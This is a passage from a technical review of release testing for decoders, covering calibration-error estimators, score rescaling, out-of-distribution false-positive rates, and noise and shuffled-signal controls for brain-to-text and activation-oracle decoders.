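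By the same arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated decoder with the same scores as the invented one would have an average ECE of about 0.012 on 700 released answers and 0.018 on all 1,000 inputs. The invented decoder's measured ECE of 0.048 is well above what chance would produce, but its ECE of 0.019 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which further inflates the measured calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after a standard correction of the scores, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

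### Better estimates and their uncertainty

Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal width. They also propose using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Using standard ECE, they chose the best correction method for three of ten models, compared with seven using their version.

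Another remedy is to subtract the inflation. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates it by simulating random variation in each bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) removes it from a related measure, the average squared gap. An answer's error is its result (1 or 0) minus its confidence. Squaring a bin's average error multiplies each error by itself and by every other error in the bin. The products of errors with themselves are never negative, so they inflate the measure even when the decoder is perfectly calibrated. Sun and colleagues keep only the products of errors from different answers, which average out to zero for a calibrated decoder.

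For the 700 answers the invented decoder released, this lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.021 to 0.013. Over all 1,000 inputs, the gap falls only from 0.068 to 0.063, because most of that miscalibration is real.

A third approach does not use bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) train a correction model on part of the test data and use it to guess whether the stated confidence for each remaining answer is too high or too low. If the guess is "too high", they subtract the result from the confidence; otherwise, they subtract the confidence from the result. The average of these differences is the estimated error. On average, wrong guesses can only lower this estimate, so it tends to be too low.

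Berta and colleagues tested which estimators come closest to the true calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of tests, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. V-ECE was significantly more accurate than smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a smoothed curve, but only about as accurate as ordinary ECE with equally filled bins. The classifiers all worked on tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the ranking may not hold for decoders.

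For a release decision, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size, because an estimate that tends to be too high may block a good decoder and one that tends to be too low may allow the release of a bad one. V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In the invented decoder, overconfidence accounts for 0.044 of the 0.048. Developers could set a tighter limit on overconfidence, since it leads users to trust wrong answers.

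No method gives an unbiased estimate in general, so testers need a confidence interval. They often use the bootstrap, which resamples the test set many times and recomputes the error. Sun and colleagues show that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small, as developers want it to be. They derive an interval that accounts for how differently the estimate behaves near zero. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs an interval for the average absolute gap, the quantity that standard ECE estimates. Both guarantees hold only as the test set grows large, and the one from Sun and colleagues also assumes that scores are spread over the whole possible range, which rules out a decoder with four scores.

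Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer whose interval for calibration error reaches zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This is a weak argument for release because a small test produces a wide interval, which can easily reach zero. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below the limit is safer.

### Rescaling the scores

Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the decoder. For a single confidence *p*, temperature scaling converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. With *T* = 2, 95% becomes 81%, 85% becomes 70%, and 50% does not change. Developers choose *T* on the tuning set, usually to reduce overconfidence.

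Scaling by a single constant *T* does not always correct a decoder's scores. The invented decoder is slightly underconfident at its highest score and overconfident at the others, and no value of *T* brings its ECE over all inputs below about 0.044. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Multiplying by 1.28 and adding −0.59 changes the four scores to 0.960, 0.836, 0.550 and 0.300, and lowers ECE from 0.048 to 0.005. These constants are fitted to the test answers themselves, so constants fitted to a separate tuning set would probably reduce ECE less.

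The rescaled scores are in the same order as before, so AUROC and the accuracy–coverage curve do not change, and at 70% coverage the decoder still releases the same 700 answers. The same is true of any strictly increasing function *h*, because a score is at least *τ* exactly when *h*(score) is at least *h*(*τ*).

This holds only if the threshold moves with the scores. If the developers rescale but leave the threshold at 0.85, the 300 answers that now score 0.836 fall below it, and coverage drops from 70% to 40%. They should therefore rescale before setting the threshold.

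Two common recalibration methods don't exactly preserve the order of confidence scores. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve with flat steps, so it can merge neighbouring scores and leave fewer usable thresholds. Temperature scaling acts on a network's raw outputs for all possible answers, so when there are many answers it can slightly reorder the top confidences of different inputs.

In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a Llama model from 0.386 to 0.154 on questions designed around common misconceptions, but left its AUROC at 0.794. On trivia questions, the method with the best risk–coverage area had an ECE of 0.242, while Platt scaling reached 0.013 with a clearly worse area. Rescaling can bring a decoder under a limit on ECE, but ranking answers better requires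 adding new information to the confidence score.

### Five confidence scores for activation oracles

Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word test to compare five sources of confidence on four activation oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Because the right word was always known, they could measure calibration and ranking.

The methods work as follows:

- **Written number:** the oracle answers, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
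- **Scored label:** instead of letting the oracle write freely, the tester computes how probable it finds the label "very high" compared with four lower ones.
- **Answer probability:** the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- **Resampling agreement:** the share of twenty sampled answers that match the most common one.
- **Forced choice:** the tester computes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and takes the highest.

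The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four oracles. Resampling agreement is at the default amount of randomness.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Scored label | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Resampling agreement | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
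| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

The Gemma-2 oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time it was asked for a number, but was right 22% of the time, which accounts for its ECE of 0.783. The larger Qwen oracle was more confident, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. The scored labels, which came from the same oracles and the same question, carried some information about correctness. "Very high" was nearly always the most probable label, but its probability tended to be higher for right answers.

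Forced choice ranked answers best on every oracle. The most confident half of its answers was right at least 90% of the time, whereas keeping the half with the highest written confidence numbers did not improve accuracy. Forced choice also more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. When the oracles wrote freely, nearly all their wrong answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". Forced choice rules these out, and it found the right word in 32% to 48% of those cases. The right word was always on the list, however, so the experiment can't show how confident forced choice would be if it were missing.

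The answer probability was best calibrated on the Gemma-2 oracle, with an ECE of 0.037, but it also ranked answers worst there, as measured by AUROC.

Recalibration increased the disagreement. Torrielli and colleagues fitted several corrections on a random half of the samples and tested them on the other half. On the Gemma-2 oracle, Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.013 for the written number and 0.019 for forced choice. By ECE alone, the written number, which was "100" almost every time, would beat forced choice, the best method in the study. Platt scaling had mapped the written number to the oracle's overall accuracy, as in the example with a constant 77%.

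The random split made recalibration look better than it would be on new secret words. On the smaller Qwen oracle, Platt scaling gave the answer probability an ECE of 0.018 with a random split, but 0.128 when fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten. For resampling agreement, Platt scaling raised ECE on new words from 0.061 to 0.094. Words differed greatly in difficulty, and this oracle got "moon" right 83% of the time but "rock" only 12%. Because of these differences, the 6,000 samples for each method and oracle, all from 20 words, are not independent. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual figures, because forced choice still had the best AUROC when Torrielli and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole words.

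### When there are no labels or candidates

Someone looking for a model's hidden objective usually has no list of possible answers and no examples with known answers, so they can't use forced choice or recalibration, or compute ECE.

Torrielli and colleagues recommend resampling agreement for this situation. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are and is separate from the constant in temperature scaling. On the Gemma-2 oracle, ECE was 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3, where the samples nearly always agreed, and 0.040 at 1.75. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the four oracles, so an auditor can't assume that a temperature tuned for one oracle will work for another. The default of 1.0 is the safest choice without labels, because its worst ECE, 0.177, was lower than that of any other free-text method.

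Ten samples are mostly enough. On the smaller Qwen oracle, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.240 with three samples, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty, while AUROC hardly changed after five. The answer probability needs only one sample and also ranks answers better than chance, so it is an option when ten samples take too much compute.

The auditor can use either score to decide what to check first, but should not read 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right. The auditor should be especially suspicious of answers that only repeat a word from the question, since the oracles often made that mistake. The auditor can then check by hand the remaining answers with the highest confidence.

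## False positives on out-of-distribution inputs

Selective accuracy and calibration error measure how a decoder performs on the kinds of input its developers tuned it for. After release, it will also receive other kinds of input, including some for which every possible answer is wrong. The out-of-distribution (OOD) false-positive rate measures how often the decoder answers these inputs instead of abstaining.

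### The rate at the release threshold

Take *M* OOD test inputs that should get no answer, and the threshold *τ* that the decoder will have after release. Then:

OOD false-positive rate = (those inputs with a score of at least *τ*) ÷ *M*

The testers need no answer key for these inputs, because every answer counts as a mistake.

Research papers usually report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary test inputs pass. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar et al., 2023) reports this figure. FPR95 makes it easy to compare methods whose scores have different scales, but its threshold is set from the test results and may be far from the one the released decoder uses.

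Suppose a brain-to-text decoder can write only English. Its developers test it on 1,000 attempts to speak English and 200 attempts to speak Spanish, for which it has no right answer. They have chosen a low threshold of 0.40 to keep coverage high.

| Threshold | English attempts answered | Spanish attempts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 88% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 95% | 8% |
| 0.40 (release) | 99% | 40% |

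The released decoder will turn 40% of Spanish sentences into English text, although its FPR95 is only 8%. FPR95 understates the false positive rate here because it is measured at a stricter threshold than the one used for release. With a stricter release threshold of 0.70, the false positive rate would be 5%, and FPR95 would overstate it.

FPR95 can also hide a change in the signal. If new recording equipment raised every score by 0.2, the threshold that passes 95% of English attempts would also rise by 0.2, and FPR95 would stay at 8%. But the released threshold would still be 0.40, so the decoder would accept even more Spanish attempts.

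Papers also differ on what they call "positive". Here a positive is an answer, so a false positive is an answer that the decoder should have withheld. A researcher who uses the confidence score to detect out-of-distribution inputs may call those inputs positive, which makes a false positive an English sentence withheld by mistake. Under that convention, FPR95 is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the Spanish attempts. That threshold is 0.70, and FPR95 is 12%. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of confidence scores for images, treats the classifier's errors as positives. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by counting "true accepts" and "false accepts". A release criterion should also state which inputs it counts and what the decoder did with them.

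The number of false answers a user sees depends on both the false-positive rate and how often out-of-distribution inputs occur. At a rate of 40% on Spanish inputs, a decoder produces four false answers per thousand attempts if 1% of attempts are in Spanish, and eighty if 20% are.

### Inputs with no right answer, new sources and corruption

A model shouldn't abstain on every unfamiliar input. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) separate changes that leave the right label intact from changes that introduce a new class. Their example is a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. It should always abstain on a picture of a meerkat or a house number, because neither label is right. An ape of a breed absent from the training data is also unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the right label.

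A decoder should abstain on inputs from a new source only if it no longer works on them. AlphaQubit 2 still worked on experiments far longer than those in its training. Activation decoders did much worse when Zhao and colleagues tested them on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each giving a patient's name, age, sex, complaint and one finding. Three decoders trained to answer questions invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases and got it right in 1% to 9%. But they got the patient's sex right at least 99% of the time, compared with 70% for a guess made without the activation. It would have been best for them to give the patient's sex and abstain on the name.

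A decoder trained to reconstruct the text invented names in only 6% to 10% of cases, because it usually left the name out. It was no better at finding the real names, getting at most 3% right.

Whether a decoder can handle a corrupted input depends on how much of the information survives. A brain-to-text decoder might cope with losing ten of its 256 electrodes but fail after losing 200. The developers have to measure where between those two points its answers stop being reliable.

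The OOD false-positive rate applies directly only to inputs with no right answer. For corrupted inputs and inputs from new sources, testers need labels. They should report coverage and selective accuracy at the release threshold separately for each kind.

Jaeger and colleagues object to benchmarks that test only whether a score can spot outliers. Such benchmarks penalise a score for accepting a shifted image that the classifier gets right, and reward it for accepting an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong. The researchers instead compared scores by the errors left after abstention, over new classes, new subclasses and 15 types of image corruption at five intensities. The best method overall was the simplest, which uses the highest probability the network gives to any class.

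### Thresholding the confidence score

The easiest way to guard against out-of-distribution inputs is to use the confidence threshold the decoder already has. For an image classifier, the confidence score is usually the highest class probability, which the network computes from one raw output per class.

With only two classes, that probability depends on nothing but the difference between the two raw outputs:

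confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference))

A difference of 3 between the two logits gives 95% confidence for any input. The network learns to produce large differences from features that separate its two classes, and an unrelated object may have one of those features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that, for this reason, confidently labels an airplane as a cat or a dog.

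An input can get low confidence without being out of distribution. For example, a quantum syndrome with two equally likely causes should get low confidence even if the training data contained thousands like it. Raising the confidence threshold would make the decoder abstain on more of these familiar inputs without necessarily catching unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring feature distance

The alternative is to look inside the network. Its features are the numbers in the last layer before the output, and unfamiliar inputs may produce unusual ones. A typical method works as follows:

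1. Run the training inputs through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class to find its centre.
3. Measure how far a new input's features are from the nearest centre.
4. Abstain if the distance is above a fixed limit.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For features *f*, class centres *μ* and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features normally vary together, its square is:

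*D*² = smallest value, over the classes, of (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each difference by that feature's usual spread, squaring it and adding up the results. A difference of 6 contributes 9 if the usual spread is 2, but only 1 if the spread is 6.

Using a network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs works only if those features distinguish them from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs. The AUROC, here the probability that an ordinary image gets a more familiar score than an image of a dog, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats' because training had never required the network to tell the two apart.

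They also measured how much a better distance could help. They gave a simple linear classifier the features of both ordinary and OOD images, which a real detector would not have. On difficult collections, it still confused some ordinary images with OOD ones. Restricting the distance to the most useful feature directions improved AUROC by more than ten points on average, but finding those directions also required OOD examples. In the case they examined closely, the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others.

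Distance might still help to catch mistakes on ordinary inputs, which is what Gogulapati tested. The study trained a network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got 92.92% of 10,000 test images right. It then compared five scores:

- the highest class probability
- entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are
- distance to the centre of the predicted class
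- a weighted combination of probability and entropy
- a weighted combination of all three

Gogulapati used separate sets of 1,000 images to find the class centres, fit the combinations and choose the thresholds. Probability, entropy and their combination all had an AUROC of 0.923 or 0.924 for ranking right answers above errors. Distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822, and adding it to the other two lowered their AUROC to 0.881.

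The weaker ranking also reduced coverage. Gogulapati accepted a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate was at most 5%. With 1,000 images for choosing thresholds, the classifier answered 84.8% of test images when using entropy, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. When using the combination of all three, it answered 80.6%, with 2.21% wrong. With only 250 images, no threshold on distance or on the combination met the requirement.

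*ShiftGuard* tested only clean images from the ten known classes, so its experiment provides no evidence about OOD inputs, and its bound holds only for new images drawn in the same way. The experiment also used one trained network and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features. Within those limits, the results are a reason not to assume that mixing distance into a confidence score can only help because it adds information.

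### Two scores with two thresholds

A developer can use separate scores for whether the input looks familiar and whether the answer looks right, rather than combining them. The decoder then answers only if each score reaches its own threshold.

Suppose testers mix the hypothetical decoder's 1,000 ordinary inputs with 200 strange ones that have no right answer. At its threshold of 0.85, the decoder answers 700 ordinary inputs, 630 of them correctly, and 100 strange ones. That makes 170 mistakes in 800 answers, or 21%. A second threshold that rejects unfamiliar inputs might remove 80 of the 100 answers to strange inputs, along with 20 correct answers to ordinary ones. The decoder would then make 90 mistakes in 700 answers, or 13%, and its coverage of ordinary inputs would fall from 70% to 68%.

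Li, Sha and colleagues build two measures on this rule. Both count any answer to an OOD input as an error:

- **DS-F1** (DS stands for "double scoring") combines the share of released answers that are right with the share of ordinary inputs that get a right answer. It is the harmonic mean of the two, at the best pair of thresholds. In the example above, adding the second threshold raises this mean from 0.70 to 0.72.
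- **DS-AURC** extends the area under the risk–coverage curve. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage of ordinary inputs, so at each coverage it takes the pair with the lowest error rate. It then averages those error rates, as AURC does.

The experiments tested classifiers on two large image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adding either "near" out-of-distribution images, which resemble the ordinary ones, or "far" images, such as handwritten digits and textures. Every test used confidence to score the answer, but the method for scoring the image's familiarity varied among more than a dozen options.

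| Ordinary images | Scores | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence alone | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best pair of scores | 0.196 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | Confidence alone | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| ImageNet | Best pair of scores | 0.226 | 0.077 |

(The values for confidence alone are ordinary AURC and those for the pairs are DS-AURC. They should be compared within a column, because the number of strange images in the mix also affects the error rate.)

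The best pair reduced the area by 15% to 21% on far images but by only 3% to 6% on near ones. Even these gains are overstated, because picking the best of many methods by its test result favors methods that did well partly by chance.

A score that performs poorly alone can still help when combined with confidence. On the far images for CIFAR-100, the Gram method alone had an AURC of 0.549, much worse than confidence, but combining the two gave the best result in the table. Mahalanobis distance also helped on ImageNet. Its AURC on far images was 0.099 alone, about the same as confidence, and 0.077 when the two were combined. This fits with Gogulapati's negative result. Most errors on ordinary images probably come from doubt between two known classes, which confidence already measures, while distance is better suited to images unlike any known class.

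Li, Sha and colleagues prove that two scores never do worse than one on their measures, but this is true by construction, because the search over threshold pairs includes those in which one threshold is so low that it rejects nothing. The search also uses the test data, including the OOD images, so DS-F1 and DS-AURC show what a decoder could achieve if its developers already knew which OOD inputs it would receive.

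One of their experiments measured how much it helps to know the kind of out-of-distribution input when choosing thresholds. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The two-score rule got an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for the single scores. Choosing the thresholds on the digits would have raised it to 31.9, a much larger gain than the one from adding a second score. The best confidence threshold also fell from 0.927 with CIFAR-10 to 0.371 with the digits. Resetting the thresholds for the final test would hide the 5.9-point loss in F1.

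### Corrupted prompts at a fixed coverage

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) fixed each method's coverage on clean prompts and then counted how many corrupted prompts the method still answered. This is close to the test needed for a release decision.

Each language model was fine-tuned in five ways, and the system uses the lowest and highest probability that the five versions gave to each candidate answer. It answers only if one candidate's lowest probability is above every other candidate's highest. If answer A gets between 0.45 and 0.70 and answer B between 0.10 and 0.50, the system abstains, because at least one version might give B the higher probability. When answers are free text, the system also adds the probability of answers it has not written out to every candidate's highest probability.

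The main test used CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, with 250 clean prompts and 250 corrupted ones in which the passage had been swapped for another. Across three models, the rule answered 31% to 48% of the clean prompts, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. It answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the corrupted prompts, and 22% to 33% of those answers were right. The accuracy figures for the corrupted prompts are very imprecise because they come from 9, 9 and 19 answers.

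For comparison, Manchingal and colleagues chose thresholds for other methods to give the same coverage on the clean prompts. The models answered up to 8% of corrupted prompts when the threshold was on entropy averaged over the five versions, and up to 16% when it was on entropy from a single model. On two of the three models, averaged entropy allowed more of these answers than the new rule did. A method based on the variety of meanings among sampled answers gave most prompts a score of zero, so no threshold could bring its coverage down to the target, and the models still answered most of the corrupted prompts.

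On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that each come with a supporting fact, the rule still let the models answer 65% to 71% of questions after the fact was corrupted, down from 87% to 92%. But 89% to 96% of those answers were right, presumably because the models had often already learned the relevant science. If testers counted every answer to a corrupted prompt as a false positive, they would reject a system that was mostly working well.

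Counting wrong answers gives a fairer comparison of the two tests. About 2% to 5% of all corrupted prompts got a wrong answer on CoQA, and about 3% to 7% did on OpenBookQA. These rates are much closer than the rates at which the system answered at all, which differ roughly tenfold.

The OOD false-positive rate should be reported with coverage, because a decoder that never answers has a rate of zero. On a third set, TriviaQA, with a passage in the prompt, the rule allowed answers to at most 0.8% of corrupted prompts, but also to only 1% to 6% of clean ones.

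### Why no collection of strange inputs is enough

Each of these tests covers only some kinds of out-of-distribution input, and a decoder can receive others after release. A low false-positive rate on Spanish doesn't establish a low rate on singing, and a test that includes both still omits other inputs. Adding more inputs of the same kinds makes the measured rates more precise but doesn't establish the rate on untested kinds.

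OOD detection also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider detectors that learn only from ordinary examples. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the best achievable performance as the number of examples grows, whichever OOD inputs it meets from a given range. They prove that this is impossible if the range is unrestricted, because ordinary and OOD inputs can then overlap.

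Suppose a faulty electrode sometimes produces a recording identical to one from normal speech. The decoder should make a prediction for such recordings if the fault causes 1% of them, and abstain if it causes 99%. The training data contain only normal recordings, so the decoder can't learn this percentage from them.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A quantum syndrome technically meets this condition because it is a string of bits. But a grid of 23 by 23 data qubits has 528 parity checks, which allow 2⁵²⁸ patterns in a single cycle, and a guarantee that assumes unlimited data is little help with that many. The theory is more favourable in narrower settings, such as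 images whose content and style clearly differ from the ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

A confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a feature distance measures whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues criticize both because neither measures whether the input came from a different source. They argue that larger models, ensembles, combined scores and training on sample outliers do not fix this, because training still doesn't require the network to learn what separates its training data from everything else.

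For a release decision, though, the source of an input matters only if it makes the answer wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar ape is no problem if the classifier labels it "ape". The criticism refutes the claim that a decoder detects OOD inputs in general. A rate measured on Spanish sentences supports a narrower claim, which can be true even if the underlying score doesn't reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs of other kinds.

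### Testing foreseeable kinds

Developers can predict many of the unusual inputs a decoder will receive. A user may switch languages, an electrode may fail, or an auditor may use an activation oracle on a model trained for a different purpose. Testing on these inputs can stop the release of a decoder that fails on them, though passing does not establish that a decoder is safe on other inputs.

False positives are also easier to prevent when the kind of strange input is known in advance. Choi and colleagues continue training a classifier on its labelled data while lowering its confidence on a separate, unlabelled mix of familiar and strange inputs. The labelled examples raise confidence on familiar inputs again, while confidence on the strange ones stays low. They prove that a threshold can then separate familiar inputs from strange ones similar to those in the mix. The proof assumes that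 training comes close to its optimum, that each input has one correct label, and that the two groups don't overlap.

In experiments, the method reduced FPR95 by 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with an earlier method that used a hand-picked set of outliers. The unlabelled mix came from the same distribution as the test data, so the method had access to examples like those it would be tested on. A hospital might have such data, such as unlabelled scans from a new site, but the developers of a new brain implant may not.

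Whatever developers do to prevent false positives, the final test needs fresh inputs of each named kind and should report a separate false-positive rate for each. If a decoder answers none of 900 blank recordings and half of 100 Spanish sentences, its combined rate is 5%, but the separate rates are 0% and 50%. Noise and shuffled signals are easy to generate in large numbers, so a combined rate can hide a high rate on harder inputs.

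It also helps to keep one kind of out-of-distribution input out of training and tuning, as Li, Sha and colleagues did with the handwritten digits. The result won't hold for every unfamiliar input, but it gives some idea of how much the decoder's performance depends on having seen a kind before. Each kind needs enough test inputs, because a decoder that answers none of 50 Spanish sentences could still answer several per cent of Spanish sentences overall.

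## Tests with noise, silence and shuffled signals

Developers of any decoder can foresee that it will sometimes receive a signal with no message in it, such as when a cable comes loose or the user stops trying to speak. Decoders that output language are prone to producing a whole sentence anyway, because their language model can generate likely text without any information from the signal.

Many of these decoders pick the text with the highest total score:

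total score = score from the signal + *α* × score for being likely text

The developers choose the weight *α*. If the signal is noise, the first score doesn't favour any particular sentence, so the decoder outputs a likely sentence that reads as fluently as a correct decoding.

Word patterns learned in training also inflate a decoder's accuracy figures. A decoder that starts every sentence with "He was" will match a few words of many reference sentences without using the signal.

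### How the control works

To measure how much the signal contributes, testers swap it for one that carries no information about the answer:

1. Fix the decoder, its language model and its threshold.
2. Measure accuracy and coverage on the real test recordings.
3. Replace each recording with noise, silence or a recording from another trial, and keep everything else the same, including its length.
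4. Run the substitutes through the whole system, language model included, and score the output against the original sentences.
5. Compare the scores, and compare how often the decoder answered.

Noise should have the same average and spread as the real signal, or the decoder may react only to a difference in strength. The decoder should abstain on noise and silence, so the share of these inputs it answers is an out-of-distribution (OOD) false-positive rate. It should still answer when given a recording from another trial, because that is a valid signal, but its answers should match the sentences from the original trials no better than guesses would.

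Suppose a brain-to-text decoder gives these results:

| Signal | Sentences answered | Words right in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 80% | 70% |
| Recording from another trial | 80% | 15% |
| Noise | 35% | 15% |

The decoder uses the signal, since accuracy falls from 70% to 15% without it. But it writes a sentence for more than a third of the noise inputs, so its threshold is too low. Testers who compared only the accuracy figures would miss this.

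Noise can be too easy a test, because a network may produce garbage on unfamiliar input even if it extracts little from real recordings. A recording from another trial looks like ordinary input, so a drop in accuracy there is better evidence that the network uses the signal. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) applies this test to electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. It shuffles the recordings among the test sentences, runs them through the same pipeline, and compares each participant's average score on correctly matched and shuffled recordings with a paired significance test.

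Testers can also train a second decoder on noise alone to find out how high a decoder can score without a signal.

### The EEG decoders that scored as well on noise

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) exposed the problem in a line of research that had reported good results. The decoders it examined take EEG recorded during reading and use a pretrained language model to generate text from it.

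They found that earlier tests had used teacher forcing without making it explicit. A language model writes one word at a time, each based on the previous ones. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the true previous words in place of the model's own. A model given "The US president George" can guess the next word without any brain signal. A real user's decoder never gets this help, because nobody knows the true words in advance.

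Jo and colleagues trained and tested models on every combination of EEG and random noise. The scores below are BLEU-1 scores for a model built on the language model BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
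| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, which were no different with EEG than with noise. For one sentence from a film review, the EEG and noise models produced exactly the same words with teacher forcing. Without it, the EEG model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

A model built on T5, another language model, scored about one point higher with EEG throughout than with noise throughout, but the gap halved on a second combination of datasets. The results show that these models did not need EEG to get their published scores, but don't rule out that EEG contains information about language.

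### How later brain-to-text papers use the control

Noise baselines have since become more common. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) decoded magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They fed their trained decoder noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the real signal, and repeated the test for several ways of using a language model. BLEU scores here range from 0 to 1.

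| How the decoder forms a sentence | Noise | Real MEG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best-scoring word each time | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Also prefers likely word sequences | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Also fills in words outside its vocabulary | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fills those in after the sentence is complete | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Real recordings always scored higher than noise. But filling in words raised the scores for noise more than those for real recordings, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 is not evidence of better brain decoding.

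In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) reported a more serious problem with a popular design that the 2025 decoder also followed. The design cuts a three-second window of MEG at the start of every word and processes all the windows in a sentence together. If the next word starts 0.3 seconds later, its window contains mostly the same samples, shifted by 0.3 seconds. The network can use this shift to estimate how long each word lasted, which narrows down what the word was.

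A decoder trained on a continuous synthetic signal, unrelated to the speech but cut at the true word onsets, identified the right word out of fifty 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for real MEG. A model that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%. When each synthetic window had its own signal, so that no samples overlapped, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The effect also appeared in 32 more people.

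Ordinary noise, generated separately for each window, would have removed the timing along with the brain activity, so the decoder would have done badly on it and therefore passed the test. A substitute signal has to keep everything about the real signal except the information the decoder is supposed to use.

Once the network processed each word separately, its accuracy on real MEG was only 9.5%, but its predictions could be combined more effectively with a language model and across repeated recordings. On 100 sentences a patient might need, drawn from a 92-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five.

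Recording length can also leak the answer. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced MEG with noise in recordings of varying length, and the decoder ranked the right answer first 66.3% of the time. With fixed-length windows and no stimulus shared between training and test data, accuracy on noise fell to near chance. With real MEG, the decoder still picked the right audio clip out of 1,464 about 44% of the time.

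*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared three EEG decoders on noise, without teacher forcing. An older model produced the same sentence for every input, whether real EEG or noise. A newer one, GLIM, still produced fluent sentences from noise. SemKey, the decoder introduced in the paper, produced gibberish from noise, and the share of the true sentence's content words that it recovered fell from 2.71% on real EEG to 0.04%.

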